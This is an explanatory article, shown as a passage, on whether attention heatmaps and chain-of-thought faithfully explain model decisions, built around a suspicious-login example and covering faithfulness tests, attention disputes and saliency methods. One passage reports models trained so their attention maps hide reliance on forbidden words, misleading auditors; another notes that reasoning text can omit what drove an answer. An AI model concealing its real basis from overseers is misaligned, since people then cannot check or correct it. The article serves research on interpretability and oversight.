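# Attention Patterns and Chain-of-Thought as Explanations of AI Decisions

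## Explaining an AI decision to the person who must act on it

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of why a model produced a particular output, meant for a person who has to act on that output. Demand for such accounts has grown as neural networks have spread into medicine, commerce and law, because these networks compute with very large quantities of numbers that have no labels a user could read. Instead, users commonly see attention patterns, which record how strongly a model weights each part of its input, or chain-of-thought (CoT), the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer. Both are by-products of the way these models work, so they are easy to display, but they may not explain the decision.

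Suppose a security analyst must decide whether to lock a payroll clerk's account. At 02:40 the account signed in from Lisbon, where the clerk does not work, on a laptop that is not in the company's inventory. A language model processed the login record and labeled it "suspicious", with a one-line explanation: unfamiliar city, unknown device. If the analyst locks the account by mistake, the clerk can't run payroll, but leaving it open may leave an intruder inside the network.

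Before deciding, the analyst may want answers to some questions:

- What did the model rely on?
- Why "suspicious" and not "normal"?
- What would have changed the verdict?
- How sure is the model?

Interrogating the decision here means asking the system these four questions and checking its answers. An attention pattern helps answer the first question at most. A chain-of-thought may not accurately describe the model that produced it, even though it can address all four questions and so looks much more informative.

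### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two qualities that earlier work often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person.

The login example shows how an explanation can be plausible but unfaithful. Suppose that nearly every night-time login in the model's training data was an attack, and that the model's verdict depends on the hour. "Unfamiliar city, unknown device" is then a plausible explanation, but not a faithful one. The analyst might call the clerk, learn about a business trip and a loaned laptop, and conclude that the reasons for the verdict no longer hold, when the model never used those reasons. Worse, the same model may pass a real intruder who signs in from Lisbon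 at two in the afternoon, and the analyst will have no reason to expect it.

Suppose the explanation had been "the hour field is 02" instead. That is faithful but not very plausible, since plenty of honest people work late. It is also the more useful of the two explanations, because the analyst can see that the reason is weak and discount it.

Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation. They also argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human ratings of explanations therefore measure plausibility.

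An explanation can improve users' decisions without faithfully showing how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, although every highlight would misrepresent what the model used. This argument seems right. A security team could still reasonably use such a display as a warning that a verdict may be wrong, but not to find out why the model reached it.

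How much this matters depends on why the person wants an explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists several ways people use each other's explanations: to learn to make better decisions, to check that the explainer has understood, to correct the explainer, to assign blame, and to justify or persuade. An analyst questioning an AI's verdict mostly wants to check it. Persuasion serves that analyst badly. The paper treats pursuing plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

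### Checking an explanation against the model

When reading an explanation cannot settle whether it is faithful, the usual test is ablation, which means removing or replacing part of the input or the model to see whether the output changes. In the login case, the analyst's tool could change only the time, from 02:40 to 14:40, and run the model again. If the verdict changes to "normal", the hour mattered. If changing Lisbon to the clerk's home city leaves the verdict the same, the city probably mattered less than the explanation implied.

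Many explanations are attributions, which score how much each part of the input contributed to the output. A heatmap that shades the words of the login record shows these scores as colours. Jacovi and Goldberg describe heatmaps as claims about relevance that researchers can test by erasure. If the claims are right, erasing the highest-scoring parts should change the decision, while erasing the lowest-scoring parts should leave it the same. Two measures generalise this test. Comprehensiveness is how much the output changes when the high-scoring parts are removed, and sufficiency is how well those parts alone reproduce the original output.

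Erasure tests rest on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently of the others, which Jacovi and Goldberg spell out without endorsing. This assumption can fail in ordinary cases. If an unfamiliar city and an unknown laptop would each be enough for a "suspicious" verdict, removing only one changes nothing, and a tool that removes one item at a time will report that neither matters. Removing both at once would reveal the dependence, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the length of the record.

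Researchers can also change a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. In activation patching, for instance, they copy activations from one run of the model into another and check whether the output changes. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) used this technique to study explanations that language models write in plain words. Its stated concern was overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. For example, the analyst might lock out an innocent clerk because the explanation read well.

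However, the same work also offers some evidence that plausible explanations tend to be faithful. When the language model GPT-4o judged plausibility, its explanations showed a positive correlation between the two qualities on two datasets. The paper urges caution because the sample was small. Even if the correlation were solid, some individual explanations would still be plausible but unfaithful, and the analyst has only one explanation to go on.

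Researchers still have no agreed measure of faithfulness. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers use different proxies instead, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that an explanation only approximates the model's process, so it loses information and will be inaccurate for some inputs. They proposed assessing how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, rather than judging whole methods as faithful or unfaithful. The analyst could then know, for example, that the tool's explanations are faithful for logins from company offices but much less so for logins from abroad.

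### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. Most current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Attention is the step in a transformer layer that moves information between tokens.

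For each token the layer computes three further vectors by multiplying the token's vector with matrices that the model learned in training. They are a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query stands for what this token needs, the key for what a token has on offer, and the value for the content it passes along. With all the queries stacked in a matrix Q, the keys in K and the values in V, the formula is

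**Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V**

where d is the length of a key vector. In words:

1. Compare the query of the current token with the key of every token it may draw on, by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. The result is one score per token. (QKᵀ does this for all pairs at once.)
2. Divide every score by √d.
3. Apply softmax: raise e, about 2.718, to the power of each score, then divide each result by the total. The outcome is a set of attention weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1.
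4. Multiply each token's value vector by its weight and add up the results.

Suppose the model is processing the last token of the login record, and its attention is divided among only three earlier tokens. (A real model would split "02:40" into several tokens.) After division by √d, their scores are 2, 1 and 0. The value column shows one invented number from each value vector.

| Token | Score | e^score | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
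|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| laptop | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 02:40 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 5 | 0.45 |

In this component of the output, "02:40" contributes several times as much as "Lisbon" because its value is large, but a heatmap of the weights would shade "Lisbon" darkest and leave "02:40" almost white. The heatmap shows how much of each token's value gets through but leaves out the values themselves.

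Dividing by √d spreads the attention weight more evenly. Vaswani and colleagues used d = 64, so √d is 8 and the scores in the example would be 16, 8 and 0 without the division. Softmax would then put more than 0.999 of the weight on "Lisbon". They added the division because they suspected that scores this large leave softmax with extremely small gradients, the signals a network learns from.

One attention head does one such calculation. A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices and so its own weights, and joins their outputs. The 2017 model had eight heads in each attention step and 18 attention steps across its two halves, which makes 144 separate grids of weights for one sentence. An attention pattern shown to a user is therefore either one of these grids or an average over many. Each layer also contains a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector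 separately, and no attention weight describes that step. From the second layer on, the vector at the position of "Lisbon" already contains information from other tokens, so a large weight on that position is not strictly a large weight on the word.

Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention "could yield more interpretable models" as a side benefit. They had seen attention heads that appeared to follow the grammar of a sentence. By 2019, other researchers were disputing whether attention weights explained a model's decisions at all.

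### Chain-of-thought and reasoning models

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Text the model has already written can therefore influence what it writes afterwards, and chain-of-thought depends on this influence.

The term "chain of thought" comes from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The Google researchers used models that had no special training for reasoning. Ordinarily, a user could put a few sample questions and answers in the prompt before asking a new question. Wei and colleagues added the intermediate steps to the sample answers. In one test question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the sample answers gave no steps, but when they did, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered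 9. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, eight worked examples raised the accuracy of Google's largest PaLM model from 17.9% to 56.9%. Those scores are now outdated, but the method changed how people used language models.

A set of controls on a different model, LaMDA, is more interesting for the analyst. LaMDA's accuracy on GSM8K was 6.5% with plain prompting and 14.3% with chain-of-thought. It fell back to 6.1% when the examples put the reasoning after the answer, and to 6.4% when the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps. The gain therefore required meaningful steps written before the answer, and didn't come from extra computation alone or from reminding the model of relevant facts. This is decent evidence that, on problems of this kind, the answer depended on the text before it.

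It also distinguishes chain-of-thought from an explanation that the analyst requests afterwards. If the model returns "suspicious" and the analyst then types "why?", the model generates its reply after the verdict, so the reply cannot have helped to produce it.

However, an answer can depend on the written steps without the steps being a faithful explanation, because they may omit something else that influenced the answer. Later experiments found such omissions. Wei and colleagues called the chain "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model" that suggests how it might have reached an answer, but said that fully characterising the computations behind an answer remained an open question. They also read 50 chains that had ended in correct answers and found that two had got there by coincidence.

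Developers then moved the technique from the prompt into training. A reasoning model is a language model that its developer has trained to write a long chain-of-thought before answering, without worked examples from the user. OpenAI's o1 models brought the idea to a wide public in September 2024. Willison pointed out in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that customers paid for the "reasoning tokens" but could not see them. The programmer Ronacher, writing in August 2026, describes these tokens as plain text that the model writes in a scratchpad before its final answer. OpenAI tells developers to expect anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem.

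### What current products show

In late 2026, an analyst using one of the leading commercial models would most likely see a summary of the model's chain of thought, or none of it. The company that builds the analyst's tool would access the model through an API (a programming interface), and the model developers' documentation describes what the API returns.

- **Anthropic.** According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain-of-thought of its Claude models. Developers can request a summary, which a different model writes. On the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, even the summary is off by default.
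- **OpenAI.** OpenAI does not expose raw reasoning tokens through its API, whose current models include GPT-6.2 Astra. A summary comes only on request.
- **Google.** Google Cloud's *Thinking* describes "thought summaries" for Gemini 2.5 and newer models. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, defines them as "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts" and leaves them off by default.

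Descriptions of a model's displayed reasoning can mislead. Google Cloud promises a view of "the full thinking process" in Agent Studio, its workbench for developers, but further down the same page it describes the panel there as a summarized thought process.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, and the change to summaries came with the Claude 4 models, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Anthropic says it summarises to prevent misuse. In *Massive Regression*, a complaint thread on Google's developer forum from the Gemini 2.5 period, a reply on Google's behalf gave a more mundane reason for summarising in the consumer app, which was that very few people read the thoughts.

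Raw reasoning is still available from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models write their chain-of-thought to a separate "analysis" channel that developers can read. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* notes that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer this for the time being. A security team that wants the unedited text can therefore use an open-weight model, though it will probably be less capable.

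The chain-of-thought may not reflect what produced the verdict, and a summary may also not accurately reflect the chain-of-thought. If the summary of the Lisbon login mentions the city and the laptop but not the hour, the analyst cannot tell whether the hour was missing from the model's reasoning or the summarising model dropped it. Claude's response includes the full chain-of-thought, but it is encrypted for Anthropic's servers to decode on the next turn of the conversation.

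## Attention weights as explanations of text classifiers

In the 2010s, researchers often drew attention weights as a heatmap over a text and presented the darkest words as the reasons for a classifier's decision. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, quoted a typical claim from 2016: "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models." They tested the claim and rejected it, which started a dispute that researchers were still publishing papers about years later. Most of the early experiments used small classifiers with a single attention step, which are much easier to follow than a transformer with many attention heads.

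### Why heatmaps looked like explanations

The typical model in the dispute is a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word, once forwards and once backwards. It produces a vector for each position in the text, called a hidden state. An attention layer passes the weighted sum of the hidden states to a final layer, which outputs a probability:

**ŷ = σ(θ · Σ αₜhₜ)**

Here hₜ is the hidden state at position t, αₜ is its attention weight, θ is a vector the model learned in training, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1.

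The model uses the weights in this calculation and learned them along with everything else. As in the later layers of a transformer, each weight applies to a vector that already contains information from the surrounding words. This complicates reading the weights as shares of responsibility, which is natural because there is one per word and they add up to 1.

### Different weights, same prediction

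Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of which words mattered, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both conditions on seven binary classification tasks, including film reviews, news topics and hospital discharge summaries, and on several question-answering and inference datasets.

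For the first check, they used two other measures of importance. The gradient shows how much the output would change if the input for a word changed slightly. Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when a single word is removed. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. A τ of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would give.

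On IMDb film reviews, τ between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, so the two rankings agreed on about 68% of word pairs. τ between attention and leave-one-out was about 0.30. When the task was to tell baseball posts from hockey posts, τ with gradients was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a much simpler encoder that processes each word separately, τ with gradients on IMDb rose to about 0.65. They suspected that the recurrent network caused the low agreement, because it mixes information from different words before attention weighs them.

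These correlations are hard to interpret. Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth, and they admitted that how strong the correlation "should" be is subjective. They did show that these two measures mostly agreed with each other better than with attention, but later work weakened that argument. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the dispute by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), describes a comparison by Neely and colleagues in which several established explanation methods agreed only slightly with one another. Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use agreement between methods as a criterion.

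In the second, more famous check, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. They first shuffled the weights at random, 100 times per text. They then searched for the weights that differed most from the original while moving the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured this difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap.

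One of their examples is a review whose writer considered walking out of a film and called it "a waste of time". The model gave it a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the heatmap highlighted "waste". The search found another set of weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the prediction was still 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. Across the datasets, the search often found weights whose difference from the originals was close to the maximum of 0.69.

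The formula above shows how this can happen. Multiplying each hidden state by θ gives one score per position, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average of those scores. Suppose the positions of "waste" and "was" both score −4.6. Then all the weight can move from one to the other and the output stays at σ(−4.6), which is 0.01. The average could even rise to −4, because σ(−4) is 0.018, which is still within the permitted change. Many positions are quite likely to have similar scores when a recurrent network has spread the evidence across the text.

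So "waste" may well have been the reason for the prediction in both cases, reaching the output through its own position in one and through the position of "was" in the other. But a reader who saw "was" in dark red on the heatmap would wrongly conclude that this word was the reason.

When the model detected diabetes in a discharge summary, however, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words in such a summary are very strong evidence. This exception and the results for the simpler encoder mean that the paper's title claims more than its experiments support. The experiments show that a heatmap over a recurrent classifier often fails to identify which words the prediction depended on, but not that attention weights always fail to do so.

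### Removing the heavily weighted items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, gave attention an easier test. They ignored everything before the attention layer and tested only whether the weights rank the layer's own inputs correctly. To remove an input, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the other weights to add up to 1. They then checked for a change in the classifier's decision, which they called a decision flip.

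Serrano and Smith's main models sorted questions into ten topics or predicted review ratings, using five classes for Amazon and Yelp. In these models, the last attention layer assigns weights to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. The table gives the percentage of test texts where removing one sentence changed the decision, added up from the figures they report.

| Dataset | Removing the top-weighted sentence | Removing a random other sentence |
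|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| IMDb | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Amazon | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| Yelp | 10.4% | 3.4% |

The top-weighted sentence clearly matters more than a random one. But in roughly 86 to 91% of cases, the model reached the same decision without the top-weighted sentence. Serrano and Smith suggest that this is partly because texts are repetitive, so several sentences may each be enough for the decision.

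Serrano and Smith therefore removed items from the highest weight to the lowest until the decision flipped. A good ranking should flip it after few removals. They compared this with removing items in random order, by gradient, and by weight multiplied by gradient. The attention order usually needed fewer removals than random order, but often more than the gradient-based orders. In all 16 models with an encoder that mixes words, the gradient order flipped the decision first on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. Some models that weighed hundreds of individual words did not change their decision until a very large share of those words had been removed, and Serrano and Smith note that such a long explanation is of little use.

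Some of their results favour attention. In 14 of 24 models, removing the item with the highest attention weight flipped the decision more often than removing the item with the highest gradient. In models with no mixing encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance, which seems a fair summary of the data. In the login example, an analyst could use a heatmap to decide which field to check first, but should not conclude that the verdict depended on that field.

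### Would a trained model arrive at those weights?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but objected to their search for alternative weights. A model learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with its other parameters. Jain and Wallace had instead replaced the computed weights with new ones, separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. An average IMDb review has 179 words, and the new weights had to match only one output number, so it was unsurprising that such weights could be found. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four alternative tests, using BiLSTMs on the binary classification tasks.

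They first tested whether the models needed attention by training versions that weighted every position equally. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1. On the diabetes dataset, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 without learned attention. On the two news datasets it barely changed, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped those two datasets because changing attention cannot reveal much about a model if attention does almost nothing for it.

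Next they trained the same model eight times with different random seeds to see how much its attention weights vary by chance. The weights were fairly stable on SST, a set of short film-review sentences. They varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for those patients less impressive.

**Guiding a simpler model.** They then gave the BiLSTM's attention weights to a simple model that sees each word without its neighbours. If the weights pick out informative words, they should help the simple model classify text. The fourth row of the table below uses weights from the last test.

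| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights helped more than the weights the simple model learned for itself, so they are not arbitrary.

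**A trained adversary.** Finally, they trained a second BiLSTM to match the first one's predictions across the whole dataset while using attention weights as different as possible. Its training minimised

**difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights**

where a larger λ puts more pressure on the weights to differ. Such adversaries do exist. On IMDb, one reached an average divergence of 0.615, out of a possible 0.69, with an F1 of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. On diabetes it was harder, and a similar divergence brought F1 down from 0.775 to 0.690. In general a trained adversary had less freedom than Jain and Wallace's search, which Wiegreffe and Pinter say exaggerated how easy attention is to manipulate.

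The last row of the table shows how the simple model performed with the adversary's weights. It did poorly on three of the four datasets, and on SST and IMDb it did worse than with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude from this that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about words, which an adversary cannot easily fake.

However, the IMDb adversary classifies reviews as well as the original model, even though its attention weights are a bad guide to the informative words. A person looking at a heatmap cannot tell which kind of model produced it. The guiding test also measures whether the weights mark words that are useful for the task to a different model, which doesn't show that the BiLSTM relied on those words for a particular prediction. The double negative in the title is therefore about right, because the paper shows that Jain and Wallace had not ruled out attention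 as an explanation but doesn't establish that attention weights are faithful.

### What counts as an explanation

By the end of 2019 the two sides agreed on more than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that, on some tasks, a model can reach the same predictions with very different attention weights, and they wrote that this should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation". The remaining disagreement was mostly about what "explanation" means.

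Jain and Wallace wanted to know which words were responsible for a prediction. By that standard, two heatmaps that highlight different words for the same output can't both be complete, and a method that permits both has failed. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation". For example, a login may be suspicious because of both the city and the hour, and an account that mentions only the city is incomplete but not false. Jain and Wallace had anticipated this objection and argued that a model with several good explanations ought to highlight all of them, though they accepted that others might settle for one that is sufficient.

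Some researchers use "explanation" in a weaker sense, to mean a plausible account that need not be faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that under this definition the alternative heatmaps are irrelevant, and only studies with people can show whether attention weights explain a prediction. Bibal and colleagues describe such a study by Vashishth and colleagues, who showed people the three most heavily weighted words in each of 200 samples. The judges agreed closely on whether those words were relevant to the prediction. This result supports the plausibility of attention weights as explanations, but it is not evidence about their faithfulness.

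Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, studied whether attention heatmaps increase people's trust in a model and their reliance on it. They considered only tasks where attention weights correlate well with the importance of the input, and concluded that attention was unsuitable as an explanation even for these tasks. But greater trust is an odd standard, because a faithful explanation can reduce trust by showing that a decision rests on a weak reason, such as the hour of the login.

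Jain and Wallace's reading seems the most relevant to someone who has to act on a decision, because calling the clerk about Lisbon tests the verdict only if the verdict depended on Lisbon.

### The case for saliency methods

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) asked why anyone would use attention to find out which words mattered when other methods are designed for that purpose. They noticed that papers in the dispute seldom stated who the explanation was for or what it should achieve. The implied user was usually a model developer who needed a faithful ranking of the input words, and Bastings and Filippova saw no good argument for using attention to meet that need.

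Their alternative is input saliency, a family of methods that score each input word by its effect on the output. The simplest is occlusion, of which leave-one-out is one version. Another multiplies the gradient for a word by the word's input vector. The gradient alone measures how sensitive the output is to changes in the input, while the product estimates how much the actual word contributed. Gradients can shrink towards zero when a model is already confident, so a third method, integrated gradients, averages them over small steps from a blank input to the real one.

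These methods typically cover the whole computation from the words to the output, while attention weights describe one point in the middle, after the network has mixed information from different words. Attention takes a little less computation to obtain, but the gradient needs only one line of code and one backward pass, so Bastings and Filippova consider the difference minor. Bibal and colleagues answer that models learn attention anyway, and that it would be useful if it could also explain them. That is a reason to try to improve attention, but it doesn't make the existing weights more faithful.

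The argument has limits, most of which Bastings and Filippova acknowledge. Deleting a word can leave a text unlike anything the model saw in training, and the output may change for that reason alone. One score per word also shows little about how words act in combination. Finally, they assume that the person using the explanation is a developer. They allow that attention could suit other users, and mention an experiment in which people finished a task faster with the help of attention that researchers had trained with human guidance.

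### Weights that point the wrong way

Softmax produces only positive numbers, so an attention weight cannot show whether a word pushed towards the decision or against it. Suppose a login is classified as "suspicious", and the heatmap shades darkest a note that the user passed a second identity check. The note may have counted heavily towards "normal" and been outweighed by the rest of the record, but an analyst would naturally read the shading as a sign that it contributed to the "suspicious" label.

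Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. Their test takes the input with the largest explanation weight, removes it, and records the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction:

**ΔC = confidence with the input − confidence without it**

If an input's weight is positive, removing the input should lower the model's confidence, which makes ΔC positive. If confidence rises instead, the explanation is wrong about the direction of the input's effect, and Liu and colleagues count a violation. They tested nine explanation methods on six tasks and nine datasets, and averaged over three ways of removing an input.

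For raw attention weights, the violation rate was 31% on Yelp reviews, 28% on news topics and 40% on questions about images. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be negative, cut the rates to 2%, 3% and 6%. One example review contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model classified it as negative, and raw attention could only give both phrases the same sign.

One weakness of the test is that it records only the direction of the change in confidence, so a trivial rise counts as much as a large one. Since Serrano and Smith had found that removing the top item often makes very little difference, some of the violations may involve changes close to zero. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring importance by removal is imperfect, and say that their results do not make attention-based explanations meaningless. Even so, a display that gets the direction of its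 most prominent item wrong in around three cases in ten is a poor basis for questioning a decision. More familiar measures did not reveal the problem. On some models that answer questions about images, raw attention had violation rates of around 40% and still did well on sufficiency.

All these errors are unintentional, but developers can also train a model to display harmless-looking weights. Bibal and colleagues describe work by Pruthi and colleagues on classifiers that relied on words they should not have used, such as gendered pronouns. After additional training, the classifiers still relied on those words, but the attention map no longer showed this, and people who saw the map concluded that the models were unbiased. An auditor should therefore not accept a clean heatmap as evidence that a model ignores a forbidden input.

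### From small classifiers to current language models

The classifiers studied in 2019 had one attention layer and often two possible outputs. A current language model has many attention heads in each of many layers and chooses each token from a large vocabulary, so the numbers above do not apply to it directly. Serrano and Smith warned that attention with several heads might behave differently.

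The effect of changing attention weights also depends on the task. According to Bibal and colleagues, Vashishth and colleagues found that attention acts like a simple gate when a model classifies a single text, but that changing the learned weights seriously harms performance when a model has to relate two texts, as in translation. Wiegreffe and Pinter noticed something similar in Jain and Wallace's results, where shuffling the weights disturbed question answering over news articles more than it disturbed classification. The finding that models work with almost any attention weights is therefore partly due to the easy tasks on which they were tested.

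Transformers also mix words together before attention weighs them. When Liu and colleagues added layers to their small models, they found more violations for almost every explanation method they tried.

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) tested language models directly in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, using questions for which they knew the right explanation. In one, the model reads a passage that falsely places the headquarters of the Welsh football club Newport County in Ankara, and must say where the club is based. The answer "Ankara" means it used the passage, while "Newport" means it relied on what it learned in training. With a good highlighting method, a reader should be able to tell which source the model used by looking at the five highest scores in the passage.

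When the passage contradicted the model's memory, attention weights from a head in the last layer eliminated only about 9% of the uncertainty about which of the two the model had used. Integrated gradients did about as badly, which counts against the view that saliency methods solve the problem. Removing one token at a time typically eliminated about 20%, though this varied a lot between models and datasets. Attention weights eliminated about 16% when Sun and colleagues took them from whichever head contributed most to the answer. All the methods got worse as passages got longer. The five models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the percentages may not hold for the leading commercial models.

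The result for the better-chosen head suggests that some attention weights in a transformer are much more informative than others, and that a heatmap alone is not enough to find them. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention visualisations as a source of hypotheses about a model, which researchers then have to test by intervening on the heads.

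## Attention heads in large language models

DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a mid-sized open reasoning model, has 48 layers with 40 attention heads each, so it computes 1,920 grids of attention weights for each text. A heatmap can mislead whether it shows one of these grids or an average of many.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example of how much heads differ. The researchers gave Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, a report of an American football game and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. The model answered 21 yards, then added a sentence saying he had made three, from 27, 21 and 25 yards. While it wrote that sentence, one head in layer 19 put most weight on the three distances in the report. Heads in layers 6 and 25 put most weight on passages that seem unrelated. When the researchers averaged over all heads,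 the highest weight fell on a seemingly arbitrary token.

### What a weight leaves out

Attention weights leave out the size of the value vectors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed to measure both together:

**contribution = attention weight × length of the token's transformed vector**

Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.67 on "Lisbon" and 0.24 on "laptop", and their transformed vectors have lengths 1 and 6. "Lisbon" then contributes 0.67 and "laptop" contributes 1.44, more than twice as much.

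For this reversal, the vector for "laptop" has to be at least 2.8 times as long as the one for "Lisbon", which is probably uncommon for ordinary words. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the lengths of these vectors in BERT, a 2018 Google model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. They found that the lengths within a head were typically within about 22% of their average, but in the most variable head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. A few kinds of token also had consistently short vectors.

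Length is also a crude measure because it ignores direction. Two long vectors can cancel each other out, and a long vector can count against the answer. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, therefore multiply each weight by the value vector and by the gradient of the answer's score. Their method did well on Llama and Mistral models in tests that removed the high-scoring words, but no method was consistently best in tests that kept only those words.

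A heatmap also doesn't show what information earlier layers have moved to a position. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found an example in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory", the first word of "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian non-profit to the position of that "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. The head apparently responds when a country does not fit with the others, which a reader couldn't work out from the words in the heatmap.

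### Attention sinks

Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so the head must attend to some tokens even when none match its query. In practice, much of the weight then goes to a few tokens that add little content, which researchers call attention sinks.

In BERT, the separator token that marks the end of a passage plays this role. Clark and colleagues noticed in 2019 that it received very large weights, although changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues explained this by showing that heads that gave the token a large weight tended to give it a short vector, so the two largely cancelled out. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for this token, but only −0.06 for ordinary words.

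In models that generate text, the sink is usually at the beginning of the text. Dangal and Shakya (2026) encountered it in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* while measuring how attention declines with distance. In Meta's LLaMA-3.2-1B, average attention to a token 80 positions back was about 90% lower than to a token 5 positions back. At 100 positions, however, it was 3.7 times as high as at 5, because the token sampled at that distance was the first in the text, so they excluded that distance from the analysis. On an unfiltered heatmap of a login record, the first token could easily be the darkest, whatever the record contains.

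### Attention rollout

Rollout is an attempt to follow information through all the layers, so that the final scores refer to the original words. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced it. In the version that *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) sets out, it has three steps:

1. In each layer, average the attention weights of all heads.
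2. Mix this average half and half with a matrix in which every token attends only to itself. This allows for the fact that a layer adds its output to the token's existing vector instead of replacing it.
3. Multiply the matrices of all the layers together.

Suppose a model has two layers with one attention head each, and its input is the record "02:40 Lisbon" followed by a token at which the model gives its verdict. In layer 1, the "Lisbon" position puts 0.9 of its attention weight on "02:40" and 0.1 on itself, while the verdict token attends only to itself. In layer 2, the verdict token puts 0.8 on "Lisbon" and 0.2 on "02:40".

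After the mixing step, the verdict token draws 0.5 from its own position, 0.4 from the position of "Lisbon" and 0.1 from "02:40". The position of "Lisbon" is by then a mixture of 0.45 "02:40" and 0.55 "Lisbon", so its 0.4 consists of 0.18 from "02:40" and 0.22 from "Lisbon".

| | 02:40 | Lisbon | Verdict token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in layer 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Rollout | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.50 |

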